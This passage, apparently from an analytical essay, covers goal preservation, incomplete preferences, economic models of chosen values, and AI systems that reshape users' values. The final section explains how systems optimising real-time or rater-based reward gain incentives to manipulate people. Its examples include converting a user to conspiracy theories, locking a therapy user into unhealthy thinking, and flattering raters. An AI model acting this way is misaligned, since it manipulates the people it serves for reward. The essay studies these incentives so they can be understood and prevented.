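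*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists ordinary causes of such gaps, including unclear options and too little time to think. It also cites an argument by Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok that incomplete preferences are consistent with preference reversals. If a gambler has no ranking of the safe bet and the long shot, she can choose one and price the other higher without contradicting anything she believes about them. The range of acceptable prices that Ariely and colleagues describe looks like a gap too.

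*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) mentions a distinction between revealed preference, which we read off from choices, and psychological preference, which it is natural to think of as incomplete. She has to take one job or the other, but she may choose arbitrarily, so her choice may not reflect a psychological preference.

Omohundro's argument that inconsistent preferences waste resources does not apply here, because his traveller who drives in circles has a circular ranking, whereas the woman has no ranking at one point. In the best-known theorem in this area, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four axioms, one of which is completeness. Because the theorem assumes completeness, it cannot show that an agent must have complete preferences. The philosopher Elliott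 Thornley has raised this objection against AI safety researchers who speak of "coherence theorems" as if mathematics alone showed that an agent without a utility function will throw away things it values.

One argument for completeness does not assume it. The woman holds an offer of A and swaps it for B, which her preferences permit. Later she swaps B for A-minus, which they also permit, and she has lost 100 pounds a year for nothing. But nothing forced her to make the second swap. She can avoid the loss by never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. This rule never requires her to choose against a preference, since she doesn't prefer A-minus to B.

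Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, holds that rationality does not require complete preferences. If so, goal preservation needs a new definition. Theorem 16 is about an agent that takes the best plan, but an agent with incomplete preferences may have no best plan, only several that no other plan beats.

Chance makes it harder to say which plans those are. Suppose she can't rank a day with her sister against a day of well-paid work, and a coin decides which she gets. Ticket 1 gives the sister on heads and the work on tails, and ticket 2 gives the reverse. Now add one pound to both prizes on ticket 1. However the coin lands, she still can't rank ticket 1's prize against ticket 2's, which suggests that she may take either ticket. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that she is rationally required to prefer ticket 1, because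 it offers the same chances of slightly better prizes. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that once preferences have enough gaps, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's other axioms conflicts with another principle that also looks plausible. Anyone proving a theorem about goal preservation for people with such gaps would have to take a side in these disputes.

### Reasons to fill the gaps

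Even if gaps in preferences are rational, they may not last. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with gaps follow plans that are worse than others available to them, and so have a reason to complete their preferences. Suppose, for example, that the woman cares about her career and her sister and has no exchange rate between them. This month she can take on a project that would advance her career by 3 units and set back her relationship with her sister by 1. She can also take a week off, which would improve the relationship by 3 and set back her career by 1.

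| Plan | Career | Sister |
|---|---|---|
| Decline both | 0 | 0 |
| Project only | +3 | −1 |
| Week off only | −1 | +3 |
| Accept both | +2 | +2 |

If she considers each offer separately, she can't rank it against doing nothing. If she then keeps what she has, she declines both offers and ends up worse off in both respects than if she had accepted both. An exchange rate between the two things she cares about would have prevented this, so she has reason to adopt one for the sake of each. Adopting one is a self-modification. An agent whose preferences have gaps might therefore change them for the same reason that an agent without gaps keeps its own, which is to do better by its current standard.

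In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen replies that the agent only needs a better rule for choosing, one that compares whole plans rather than single offers. The agent should discard any plan that is worse than another available one and choose freely among the rest. Here the woman would discard "decline both" and could pick any of the other three. Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule and knows what choices may come up never ends up with a plan that is worse by its own preferences than one it could have had, even under uncertainty.

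People often don't know that. If the woman gives up A for B and is then unexpectedly offered A-minus, under the rule she must stay with B, because she could have had A. She then acts as if she preferred B to A-minus, although she has no such preference. Petersen shows that such effects are limited. If her options fall into groups, so that she can compare any two options within a group but none across groups, then at least one option from each group stays open to free choice however many decisions she faces. People's options don't seem to divide so neatly. A raise of 100 pounds doesn't help the woman decide between the promotion and the job near her sister, but a raise of 100,000 might. In that case she can compare the better-paid promotion with both the original promotion and the job near her sister, so the options no longer divide into separate groups. The rule also requires her to remember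 what she has turned down.

One reader of Petersen's post objects that the rule only moves the completion to the start. Once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan. The table supports this objection. The woman would choose "project only" if career had more than three-quarters of the weight, "week off only" if it had less than a quarter, and "accept both" if it had something in between. Petersen replies with the example of a mule that cannot rank hay against water. When we see it walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it has not come to prefer hay. Which of them is right depends on what we want to know. The woman's employer has to plan around what she does and can ignore the difference. But the difference matters a great deal if we are asking whether her values changed, because she could have chosen differently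 without caring about anything new.

### Who fills them?

Suppose she does adopt an exchange rate. Any weight on her career between a quarter and three-quarters leads her to accept both offers, so her reason for adopting a rate doesn't determine which one she should pick. The choice affects later decisions, such as whether to take a posting that would advance her career by 1 unit and set back her relationship with her sister by 2. She would accept it with a weight of 0.7 on career, since 0.7 is more than 0.3 × 2, but refuse it with a weight of 0.3.

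An assistant that helps her think about the first two offers could leave her with either weight. Her January preferences do not rank the two results, so they give her no grounds to object to either. The argument for goal preservation does not protect her here, because it applies only to rankings she already has. That is enough for Gandhi, who would rank killing people near the bottom however he filled the gaps in his preferences.

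If a social security number can fix a price inside someone's range, an assistant's first suggestion might fix an exchange rate in the same way, though Ariely and colleagues did not test anything like this. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the general problem that people construct preferences while using AI systems. If we judge a system only by how well it satisfies the preferences people express, we cannot tell whether it respects them or has shaped what they want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that AI systems should model the gaps in people's preferences explicitly. An assistant that did so could at least tell the woman that she had not yet made up her mind.

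Filling a gap in her preferences twice is riskier than filling it once. Suppose the assistant leads her in spring to put her sister first, and she gives up A for B. In autumn it leads her to put her career first, and she gives up B for A-minus, the promotion at lower pay. Each change fits her January preferences, but she ends up with A-minus, which those preferences rank below A. She could have prevented this by remembering in autumn what she had turned down in spring.

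### A person as several parts

The career and the sister could also matter to different parts of the person. Jan Kulveit describes a "self-unalignment problem", in which parts of a person want different things, so an AI system that tries to do what the person wants has to take some position on the conflict. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's *shard theory* is one account of where the parts come from. On this theory, a person's values are many separate influences on her decisions, each built up by past rewards in particular situations and activated again in similar ones.

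This would explain why two ways of asking a question can produce different rankings, since each may activate different influences. It also suggests one source of gaps in a person's ranking. If she counts one option as better only when all her parts agree, she leaves two options unranked whenever her parts disagree about them. But gaps do not prove that she has parts, because a single-minded person who lacks information or time can also have gaps.

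On this view, the woman may have gained no new values during the year. Perhaps she always cared a little about animals, but only when something reminded her of them. The evening conversations reminded her often, and by December the concern also came up at work and in shops. She cared about the same things in December as in January, but in different proportions.

It is hard to say what goal preservation would mean for her. If it means keeping the proportions fixed, we need to know which proportions were hers, since they varied with the time of day. If it means that each part protects its own share, we should expect conflict inside her, with her ambition pushing her to delete the app. That may describe some people, but it assumes each part has the foresight of a whole agent, which shard theory doesn't require. The more modest conclusion is that a record of her values depends on where she makes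 it. If in January she honestly lists what she cares about, she will probably rank the promotion higher at her desk than at her sister's kitchen table.

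## Is there a formal theory of people who choose their own values?

Since the 1950s, economists have studied how people plan around predictable changes in their own preferences. For example, a woman who knows that she wants a promotion more when she is at work than when she is at her sister's house can refuse to decide about it at work. More recently, economists have also modelled people who choose what they will value.

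### Changes of taste that people can foresee

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a man who decides today how to spread his spending over the years ahead. Even if everything turns out as he expected, he generally won't keep to the plan unless he discounts the future at a constant rate. He may keep putting off saving until next year, much as Scott Alexander kept putting off the end of his evening of computer games.

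If he never notices this, he becomes what Strotz calls a "spendthrift". If he does notice, he can commit himself in advance. Strotz chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. The man can also practise "consistent planning", which means rejecting every plan he knows he won't carry out and choosing the best of the rest.

Strotz thought that most people start life with the spendthrift's way of discounting and that their upbringing makes them prudent. Upbringing might change a child's tastes, so that she is no longer tempted by immediate rewards. Or it might leave her tastes unchanged and teach her to plan around them, in which case she will still binge sometimes. Two prudent adults could therefore behave alike most of the time even though upbringing changed the tastes of only one.

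Strotz's man enjoys the same things throughout. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* describes a 1976 example from Peter Hammond in which a person's preferences reverse. He is considering an addictive drug. He would most like to take it for a while and stop before it harms him, and he would rather never start than become an addict. But once he has started, he will prefer to continue.

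A naive chooser ignores the coming change, starts, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated chooser realises that he would not stop in time, so he compares addiction with abstaining and never starts. Edward McClennen later described a resolute chooser, who starts and then stops as planned, even though by then he would prefer to go on.

The naive chooser closely resembles the ignorant agent of Everitt and colleagues, and the sophisticated chooser resembles their realistic agent. The resolute chooser has no counterpart in their model, where an agent with new goals always acts on them. Yet resolute people may be common. The economist John Hey and colleagues asked people to divide a sum of money in two stages, with a random event in between, and classed most of them as resolute, a significant minority as sophisticated, and rather few as naive or myopic. But dividing money doesn't change what a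 person wants, as a drug can, so resolve may be harder than the experiment suggests.

### A model of chosen worldviews

In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021) model a person who chooses her own values. She has a *worldview*, which rates each action she could take with a number. In every period she takes the action that her current worldview rates highest, and she picks her worldview for the next period. She can change worldviews without penalty. She can also mix them, and a mixture of 70 per cent one and 30 per cent another averages their ratings in those proportions.

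To compare possible futures, she scores each later action as

$$(1-\lambda)\times(\text{worth by her worldview then}) \;+\; \lambda\times(\text{worth by her worldview now})$$

The number λ lies between 0 and 1, and a high λ means low *mindset flexibility*, which is the weight she gives to the later worldview. She discounts later periods at a constant rate. She also knows that her later selves will choose by their own scores and that she cannot bind them.

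Suppose the woman with the assistant can choose between an ambitious worldview and a family worldview, which rate two ways of life as follows:

| Worldview | Career | Quiet job near her sister |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 6 | 2 |
| Family | 3 | 10 |

She is ambitious now. If she stays ambitious, she will pursue her career and score 6 a year. If she adopts the family worldview, she will take the quiet job, which her later self will rate at 10 and her present self rates at 2. The change is therefore worth (1−λ) × 10 + λ × 2, or 10 − 8λ, a year, which exceeds 6 if λ is below 0.5.

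She would not make the opposite change at any λ. With the family worldview, she scores 10 a year by staying as she is. Becoming ambitious would score (1−λ) × 6 + λ × 3, or 6 − 3λ, which is never more than 6. So two people with the same λ can differ in how firmly they hold their values, because a person with one worldview rates her favourite action higher than a person with the other rates hers.

### When she changes and when she does not

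Proposition 1 covers two worldviews and two actions, where the best action under each worldview has a higher value under that worldview than under the other. Bernheim and colleagues prove that in the next period the person adopts one pure worldview, rather than a mixture of the two, and keeps it. The value of any action she expects to take is fixed under her present worldview, so her choice of next worldview affects only how much she will enjoy the action. She will enjoy it most under the worldview that gives it the highest value, and less under a mixture.

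Her starting mixture determines which worldview she adopts. With λ = 0.8, the tipping point in the example is about 73 per cent ambitious. She becomes wholly ambitious if she starts at 75 per cent, but if she starts at 70 per cent, she adopts the family worldview for next year even though she still prefers the career today.

Proposition 2 is the theory's closest result to goal preservation, and it holds for any number of worldviews. If a single action is best under a person's worldview, and that action scores higher under her worldview than under any other, then she keeps her worldview whenever λ is high enough. For the ambitious woman, that means above 0.5.

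The condition about other worldviews matters a great deal. Suppose that instead of the family worldview she could adopt a contented one, under which she would rate the career at 8 and the quiet job at 10. Both ratings are higher than under the ambitious worldview, which Bernheim and colleagues call *happiness dominance*. She would enjoy her career more if she were more contented. But if she became wholly contented, she would take the quiet job, which she now rates at only 2.

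Ideally she would become two-thirds contented, which is as far as she can go while still choosing the career, and stay there. But a woman who is two-thirds contented will want to go the rest of the way. All she can do is approach that point in steps, which delays the end. According to Proposition 3, she ends up wholly contented at every λ strictly between 0 and 1. Their formulas, with a discount factor of 0.9 a year, give these dates for when she first takes the quiet job:

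| λ | If the alternative is the family worldview | If it is the contented worldview |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | year 1 | year 1 |
| 0.5 | a tie | year 3 |
| 0.7 | never | year 38 |
| 0.9 | never | year 64 |
| 0.99 | never | year 109 |

With λ = 0.9, she becomes 61 per cent contented in the first year, hardly changes for about sixty years, and then converts. This raises her score from 6 to about 6.1 a year until the last step. The quiet job would then score only 2.8, but after 64 years of discounting, that score has about a thousandth of its full weight. The careless agent in Tětek and colleagues' Theorem 7 accepted a distant loss for the same reason, but the woman, unlike that agent, makes no mistakes.

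Bernheim and colleagues also let a person in this position choose how flexible her next self will be. Whenever she picks a mixture that clearly favours the old action, she picks the lowest flexibility available (Proposition 7), because a less flexible self will convert more slowly. This looks like a human form of goal preservation, although it protects her behaviour more than her values.

### Stepping stones and closed doors

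Proposition 6 shows that an extra worldview can undo the protection that Proposition 2 gives. With λ = 0.8, the ambitious woman would never adopt the family worldview directly. But when there is also an intermediate worldview that rates the career at 8 and the quiet job at 9, Bernheim and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which she reaches the family worldview in year 45. In an equilibrium, each self makes the best choice she can given what her later selves will do. She never adopts the intermediate worldview completely, but mixing it in makes her career more enjoyable and gradually brings the last step within reach.

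A temporary restriction can also have a permanent effect. Suppose the woman, again with λ = 0.8 and only the two original worldviews, is shut out of her career for some years. She has to take the quiet job, which she'd enjoy more with the family worldview. By Proposition 9, if the restriction lasts long enough (eleven years is enough here), she adopts that worldview immediately and keeps it when the career reopens. She foresees this and agrees to it, but only because somebody else removed the option she preferred.

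### What happens without foresight

Bernheim and colleagues also describe a naive person, who expects to keep whichever worldview she picks next. Suppose she works as an executive, has λ = 0.5, and could adopt the worldview of a teacher or a nun.

| Worldview | Executive work | Teaching | Convent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Teacher | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Nun | 1 | 1 | 10 |

As an executive, she scores staying at 6, becoming a teacher at 6.5 and becoming a nun at 5, so she becomes a teacher. As a teacher, she scores staying at 8 and becoming a nun at 8.5, so she enters the convent, which she would have refused as an executive. If she had foreseen the second change, she would have compared a steady 6 with one year at 6.5 and 5 every year after. She would have remained an executive, given a discount factor of 0.9 and only these three worldviews to choose from.

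According to Proposition 4, a naive person never cycles between worldviews if, for every action, there is a worldview that would choose it and that rates it higher than any other worldview does. Each time she switches, she gives up an action she currently rates above the new one, so she can gain only if her new self will rate the new action higher than she rates her current one. These ratings (6, 8 and 10 in the example) therefore rise with every switch, and because the number of actions is finite, she must eventually settle, though her first self may hate where she does.

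This pattern is like Gandhi's with his pills, except that nobody pays her. It also makes the naive model the closest of these to the woman's real year with the assistant. The model still fits poorly, because a naive person knowingly chooses which worldview to adopt, and the woman wasn't aware of a set of worldviews to choose from.

### Staying in between

Most people seem to have mixed values, so a theory in which everyone becomes single-minded would be hard to believe. Bernheim and colleagues conjectured that people with low flexibility would end up with pure worldviews even in more general settings. *Persistent mixed worldviews in the theory of chosen preferences* (Liu, 2026) disproved this with a counterexample in which a compromise between worldviews persists.

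In Liu's example, two worldviews both rate a compromise action at 0. Each rates its own favourite action at 1 and the other's favourite at −3. A person who gives the two worldviews equal weight rates either favourite at −1, so she takes the compromise. If she converted to one worldview, she would take its favourite action, which her later self would rate at 1 and her present self rates at −1. With weight λ on her present self's rating and 1 − λ on her later self's, converting scores 1 − 2λ. This is negative when λ is above 0.5, so she never converts and always takes the compromise.

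The result depends on the two sides rating the compromise exactly equally. Liu also proves that if every action the person might take has a single worldview that rates it highest, she always ends up with a pure worldview, provided an equilibrium exists. But if the two sides differ only slightly about the compromise, she may keep choosing it for a very long time before that happens. Within a human lifetime, then, near agreement may have the same effect as exact agreement.

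### The two ends of the scale

The two ends of the λ scale roughly correspond to two of the agents that Everitt and colleagues describe. This comparison is ours and rests only on the definitions in the two models.

With λ = 1, a person, like the realistic agent, judges her whole future by her present worldview while foreseeing that her later selves will act on their own worldviews. The ambitious woman scores the family worldview at 2 and rejects it. She does not mind which worldview she has as long as it leads to the same actions, and Theorem 16 leaves the realistic agent the same freedom.

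With λ = 0, she judges each future period by whatever worldview she will have then, as the hedonistic agent does. She scores the family worldview at 10 and adopts it. But the hedonistic agent can write itself a goal that every event satisfies, while the woman has to pick from the worldviews that exist for her. She would resemble the chess agent that stopped caring about chess only if everything scored 12 under one of those worldviews, because she would then adopt it.

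The models differ in other ways too. At any λ below 1, how good the woman's future is depends partly on what she will value, which Everitt and colleagues rule out by assuming modification-independence. In Bernheim and colleagues' model, her present actions also have no effect on her later options or worldviews, so a year in a job changes neither her skills nor her outlook. This simplifies the proofs but is unrealistic.

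People are presumably somewhere between the two ends, so it matters whether goal preservation still holds when λ is slightly below 1. It holds against the family worldview for λ down to 0.5, but fails against the contented worldview at any λ below 1. At λ = 0.9 this failure would hardly show in what she does, since she keeps her career for 63 years. But most of her outlook is already the new one after one year, so asking her about her goals would reveal a change that her employment record doesn't show.

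### Nobody seems to have measured λ

According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), researchers had not yet tested the theory of Bernheim and colleagues. No later measurement of λ seems to exist. Measuring λ would be difficult, partly because of the theory itself.

The scores only make sense if a rating of 6 by one worldview means the same amount as a rating of 6 by another. Liu points out that adding a constant to one worldview's ratings can change which worldview a person chooses, even though it leaves all that worldview's rankings the same. If we add 5 to both of the ambitious worldview's ratings, the career is worth 11 and the quiet job 7. Becoming family-minded is now worth 10 − 3λ, which is always less than 11, so she never changes. If we see an ambitious woman refuse to change, we can't tell from her choice alone whether she has a high λ or has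 a low λ and gets a great deal out of being ambitious.

Strotz had faced the same problem. He wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and comparing their satisfactions is as hard as comparing those of different people. If we asked people who have changed how satisfied they were before and after, they would judge their earlier satisfaction from memory and by their new values.

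Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2023), in *Revealed deliberate preference change*, avoid the comparison by working from choices. In their model, a person changes her preferences by making some attribute of her options relevant or irrelevant. In their example, an employer who stops discriminating makes race or gender irrelevant when choosing between candidates. If a person's successive changes come from consistent deliberation, she acts as though she were maximising a *meta-preference*, a ranking of the preferences she could have. The theory is testable because some sequences of changes would not fit any such ranking. If people passed the test, this ranking would stay fixed while their ordinary preferences changed, and goal preservation might apply to it.

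### Giving past selves a say

Bernheim and colleagues describe how people might weigh their present and later values, without saying how they ought to. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person ought to choose by a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves.

Giving weight to past selves can change the decision. Suppose the woman gives her present self a weight of 0.4 and her future self 0.6. The quiet job scores 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8 and the career scores 6, so she should change. Now suppose that at twenty she was even more ambitious, rating the career at 9 and the quiet job at 1. If she moves a weight of 0.1 from her future self to that past self, the quiet job scores 5.9 and the career 6.3, and she should stay.

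It is hard to justify one set of weights over another. A person might owe something to a past self who made sacrifices for a project, or she might think the ambitions she had at twenty have no claim on her. Her present self has to set the weights, and if her values change she may set them differently next year, so the weights would need preserving as much as the values do.

Some choices also set the standard by which the person will later judge them. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a man who, if he marries, will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that his own falls short, and wish he were single. If he stays single, he will be less demanding and wish he were married. Averaging can still give an answer by adding up how each self rates the life it actually has. If the married self and the single self both rate their own lives at 4, the ratings cancel out and his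 present self decides. But the sum ignores his regret, because a 4 from someone who wishes he had chosen otherwise counts the same as a 4 from someone who doesn't. This regret cannot arise in the model of Bernheim and colleagues, where each self can take whichever action it now prefers.

### Changes that nobody can evaluate beforehand

All these calculations need a number for how the later self will rate her life. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that a person cannot have that number before some of the most important changes. Her examples include having a first child and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire. You can learn what such an experience is like only by having it, and it also changes what you care about. Before the child is born, Paul argues, you cannot rationally assign a value to being its parent by imagining the life.

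Pettigrew replies that this is ordinary uncertainty about an unusual subject. You can ask people who have been through the change and use the share who give each answer as its probability. Suppose half of the ambitious people who took up the family worldview came to rate the quiet job at 10 and the other half only at 4, and none of them could go back. The woman's best estimate is the average, 7, so changing is worth 7(1−λ) + 2λ, or 7 − 5λ. This exceeds 6 only if λ is below 0.2, compared with 0.5 when she was sure of the 10.

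Paul objects that this procedure asks a person to set aside her own view of her future and make a deeply personal choice from other people's reports. The reports are also harder to interpret if the experience changes everyone who has it. New parents may say they are glad either because parenthood is good or because it has made them into people who are glad of it, and their ratings would be the same in both cases. The difference doesn't matter if λ = 0, since only the later rating counts. If λ = 1, the later rating is ignored and the woman mainly needs to know what she would do after the change, so Gandhi can refuse his pill without knowing what it is like to enjoy murder. Setting λ = 1 only partly avoids the problem for parenthood, because the experience itself may be part of what she now wants from having a child.

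Paul suggests that people should make such choices based on whether they want to discover who they would become. Someone who decides this way has not scored her later values, so no setting of λ describes her.

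## What changes when an AI system does the modifying?

In the last section's models, people choose their later values, or at least the step that leads to them. The woman with the assistant chose neither. If anything changed her, it was a year of replies, and an AI system picked each one.

Everitt and colleagues do not cover this case. They refer readers to *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, by Orseau and Ring (2012), for environments that can rewrite the agent.

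### An agent inside its environment

In most mathematical models of agents, the environment sends the agent observations and receives its actions, but cannot alter the computation in between. Orseau and Ring remove this restriction in two steps. They first let the agent and environment share computer storage, so that the environment can alter the agent. Then they have the environment carry out all of the agent's computations, as the physical world carries out the workings of a brain.

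The result is a new measure of intelligence for agents whose environment computes them, can modify them, and limits them in time and space. It doesn't show whether such agents keep their goals. But it blurs the distinction Everitt and colleagues drew between changes an agent chooses to make to itself and changes other people make to it, because both are the same kind of event if the environment computes the agent.

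Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, judged this a better fit for the real world than the traditional framework. But they also found that an agent that treats its future selves as ordinary parts of the environment can run into problems of self-reference, much like the Löbian obstacle. In their model, one naive way of reasoning lets the agent put off an important task forever.

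The framework is realistic for people but not very informative. It treats the weather and an AI assistant alike as parts of the world that modifies a brain, but only the assistant picks its actions to score well on some objective. To study the assistant, we need a model in which the AI system does the optimising and can change the person's values, among other things.

### The dynamic-reward model

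*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a 2024 paper by Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and colleagues, opens with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that request and help her order fast food. The assistant has to choose which of the two requests to follow.

The model is a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

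- a set of states of the world, $S$;
- a set of *cognitive states*, $\Theta$, which cover everything that affects how the person evaluates events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- a set of actions, $A$, which belong to the AI system;
- a rule, $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$, that gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state;
- a reward function, $R_\theta$, for each cognitive state, which scores whatever the system might do.

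Only the AI system has a policy here, meaning a rule for how it acts. The person is part of what the system acts on, and any actions she takes are part of the world's response to it.

A case is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Alice's case is ambiguous if her two selves would want different behavior from the assistant.

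### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a believer or stays one. If it does nothing, he is his ordinary self at the next step. The two Bobs score the system's actions like this:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Believing Bob | −100 | 100 |

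Each Bob also uses his current scores to judge times when he will be the other Bob. Ordinary Bob wants never to see the material, even if he becomes a believer, and believing Bob wants always to see it.

Suppose the designers want Bob to be satisfied at every moment, so they score each step by the reward function he has at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this objective *real-time reward*. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 by Bob's old values, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones.

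| Steps the system plans for | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

A system that plans for three or more steps will therefore convert him. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, because they count clicks from users as those users are when they click.

A real-time system changes Bob for much the same reason that the hedonistic agent of Everitt and colleagues changed itself.

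Real-time reward can even go against a preference that all of a person's selves share. Suppose someone in one state of mind scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and in another state scores each 20 points higher, at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction, but a system that plans for two or more steps will still influence the person into the second state, because everything scores higher there. Liu pointed out the same difficulty in the theory of chosen worldviews, but there the person compared the worldviews herself. Here the comparison depends on whatever scale the designers' measurements produce.

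Carroll and colleagues then tell a different story with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise. After it does, she feels energetic and is glad of the nudges. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but no rule based only on the numbers can do both. We would also have to know more about how each change comes about, which is what tests of legitimate value change examine.

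### Influence compared with what?

To say that a system influenced someone, we need to know what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues define a person's *natural reward evolution* as the probability of each sequence of reward functions she could go through if the system never acted. A policy influences her if it changes those probabilities. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every optimal policy for it influences her.

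To judge whether the assistant influenced the woman, we compare her with what she would have become without it, not with what she was before. If her sister would have got her worrying about hens anyway, the assistant did not influence her in that respect, but it did influence her if it kept her the same when she would otherwise have changed. We cannot tell from her life alone which of these happened. It is also unclear what "doing nothing" means for an assistant. She might have had no app at all, or one that only looked up train times, and she could have turned out differently by December in each case. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice.

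Their definition of an influence incentive ignores purpose. If designers reward a system only for behaving randomly, and random behaviour happens to change people, the system has an influence incentive even though it gains nothing from the change. Earlier researchers mostly used a narrower notion. They wanted systems that had no reward to gain by changing people, and they hoped that accidental changes would be fairly harmless. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues made this hope precise in 2022, but their own simulation of a recommender system suggested that it would be wrong in many real settings.

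### Planning further ahead

In 2020, David Krueger and colleagues argued for systems that plan only one step ahead, so that they would have no incentive to change people now for later reward. Bob's case supports this argument, since a system that plans one or two steps ahead does not change him.

Theorem 1 of Carroll and colleagues shows why longer plans are dangerous. It covers a person with two possible reward functions in a finite world without chance. One action switches her from the first to the second, and nothing switches her back. If the system can earn a higher average real-time reward per step after the switch than it ever could without it, and it plans far enough ahead, then every optimal policy switches her.

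This is because the system takes the loss from the switch once and collects the gain at every later step. Bob's case falls just outside the theorem, because he recovers whenever the system does nothing, but the same arithmetic applies. The first conspiracy theory scores 110 less than doing nothing would have, and each later one scores 90 more, so it takes two later ones to make up for the loss. Even a gain of only 1 per step would make up for a loss of 1,000 after about a thousand steps, and an assistant used daily could get through that many in a few months.

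The theorem establishes which policy is best, but training may not produce it. Carroll and colleagues left open whether real recommender systems had learned harmful long-term strategies.

Short plans can also hide delayed harm. Clickbait, for example, gets a reader's attention now but makes her distrust the site later. A system that looks one step ahead will always choose it, whereas one that plans further will account for the later loss. YouTube experimented with longer planning partly for this reason. But longer planning might also make it worthwhile to get people addicted, which a one-step system could not work towards. In one deliberately strange example from the paper, influence is best exactly when the number of steps is odd.

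It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. Suppose a recommender picks each video by predicting how long the viewer will then stay on the site. It makes one choice at a time, but its prediction depends on what it will recommend afterwards. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers keep retraining it on new data and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system that planned the whole session.

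### Eight ways to score a changing person

If changing the length of the plan can't solve the problem, a better objective might. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, using the examples of Bob and Derek, the second of which they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing to pursue it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it and score each step at −10.

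| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | the person's at each step | converted | left alone | favours making people easier to please |
| Final | the self he ends up as | converted | made a poet | ignores every earlier self |
| Initial | the self he starts as | left alone | made a poet | can lock him in or push him away |
| Natural shifts | the selves he would have had without the system | left alone | made a poet | cannot help him improve on that path |
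| Constrained real-time | his at each step, if his natural evolution stays the same | left alone | left alone | often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | his present self, for one step | left alone | made a poet | misses delayed harm |
| Privileged | one self that the designers pick | depends | depends | someone has to pick |
| Unanimous | every self he could become | left alone | left alone | often allows only inaction |

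The results for Bob assume that he starts as his ordinary self. Those for real-time reward also assume that the system plans for at least three steps.

The last objective, ParetoUD, is the paper's own proposal. A policy qualifies only if it does at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the qualifying policies, the system picks one that no other improves on. This permits some influence. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Every possible version of Taylor considers staying stuck the worst outcome, so the system may push Taylor toward either career.

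But the rule gives a veto to every self a person could become, however unlikely or unpleasant. If some sequence of replies could turn the woman into someone who enjoys cruelty to hens, that person's scores count too. Because Diana has the same numbers as Bob, any objective that leaves Bob alone for the sake of his ordinary self also leaves Diana alone, so she stays on her sofa. The two objectives that leave both Bob and Derek alone by design do so mostly by leaving everyone alone.

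Chatbot training usually relies on people's ratings of replies. Carroll and colleagues match this, with many simplifications, to final reward or myopic reward. A rater scores a reply after reading it, so a reply that persuades the rater to approve of it scores well. The researchers suggest this may help explain flattery in chatbots.

### Holding a person to her starting values

The initial-reward objective is the closest counterpart to goal preservation. A system with this objective predicts how a person will change and scores her whole future by the values she has now, as the realistic agent does with its own future. We might expect the system to protect her current values, and sometimes it protects them more than it should.

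Suppose Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the designers measure his reward function. The system will then show him conspiracy theories forever, and if he recovered by chance, it would convert him again. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a therapy chatbot learns what its user currently endorses and encourages unhealthy habits of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. They call this *reward lock-in*. Measuring a user's values again every month may not help, because if the system keeps him in one state of mind, he may report the same values each time.

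In other cases, pursuing the same objective moves people away from the values it serves. Derek's assistant turns him into a poet who hates poetry. In a more contrived case, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. The system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. The original Charlie scores this outcome at 0, up from −1, but the anxious Charlie scores it at −5.

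The system has the realistic agent's foresight and judges by a fixed standard, but it does not preserve the values it started from, because the person whose values change is not the one who acts later. Omohundro's book lover has to guard its love of books because its later self will be in charge. In Derek's case, the assistant makes the decisions, and it goes on serving the original Derek however miserable the new one is. It has a reason to protect his values only if they affect what happens next.

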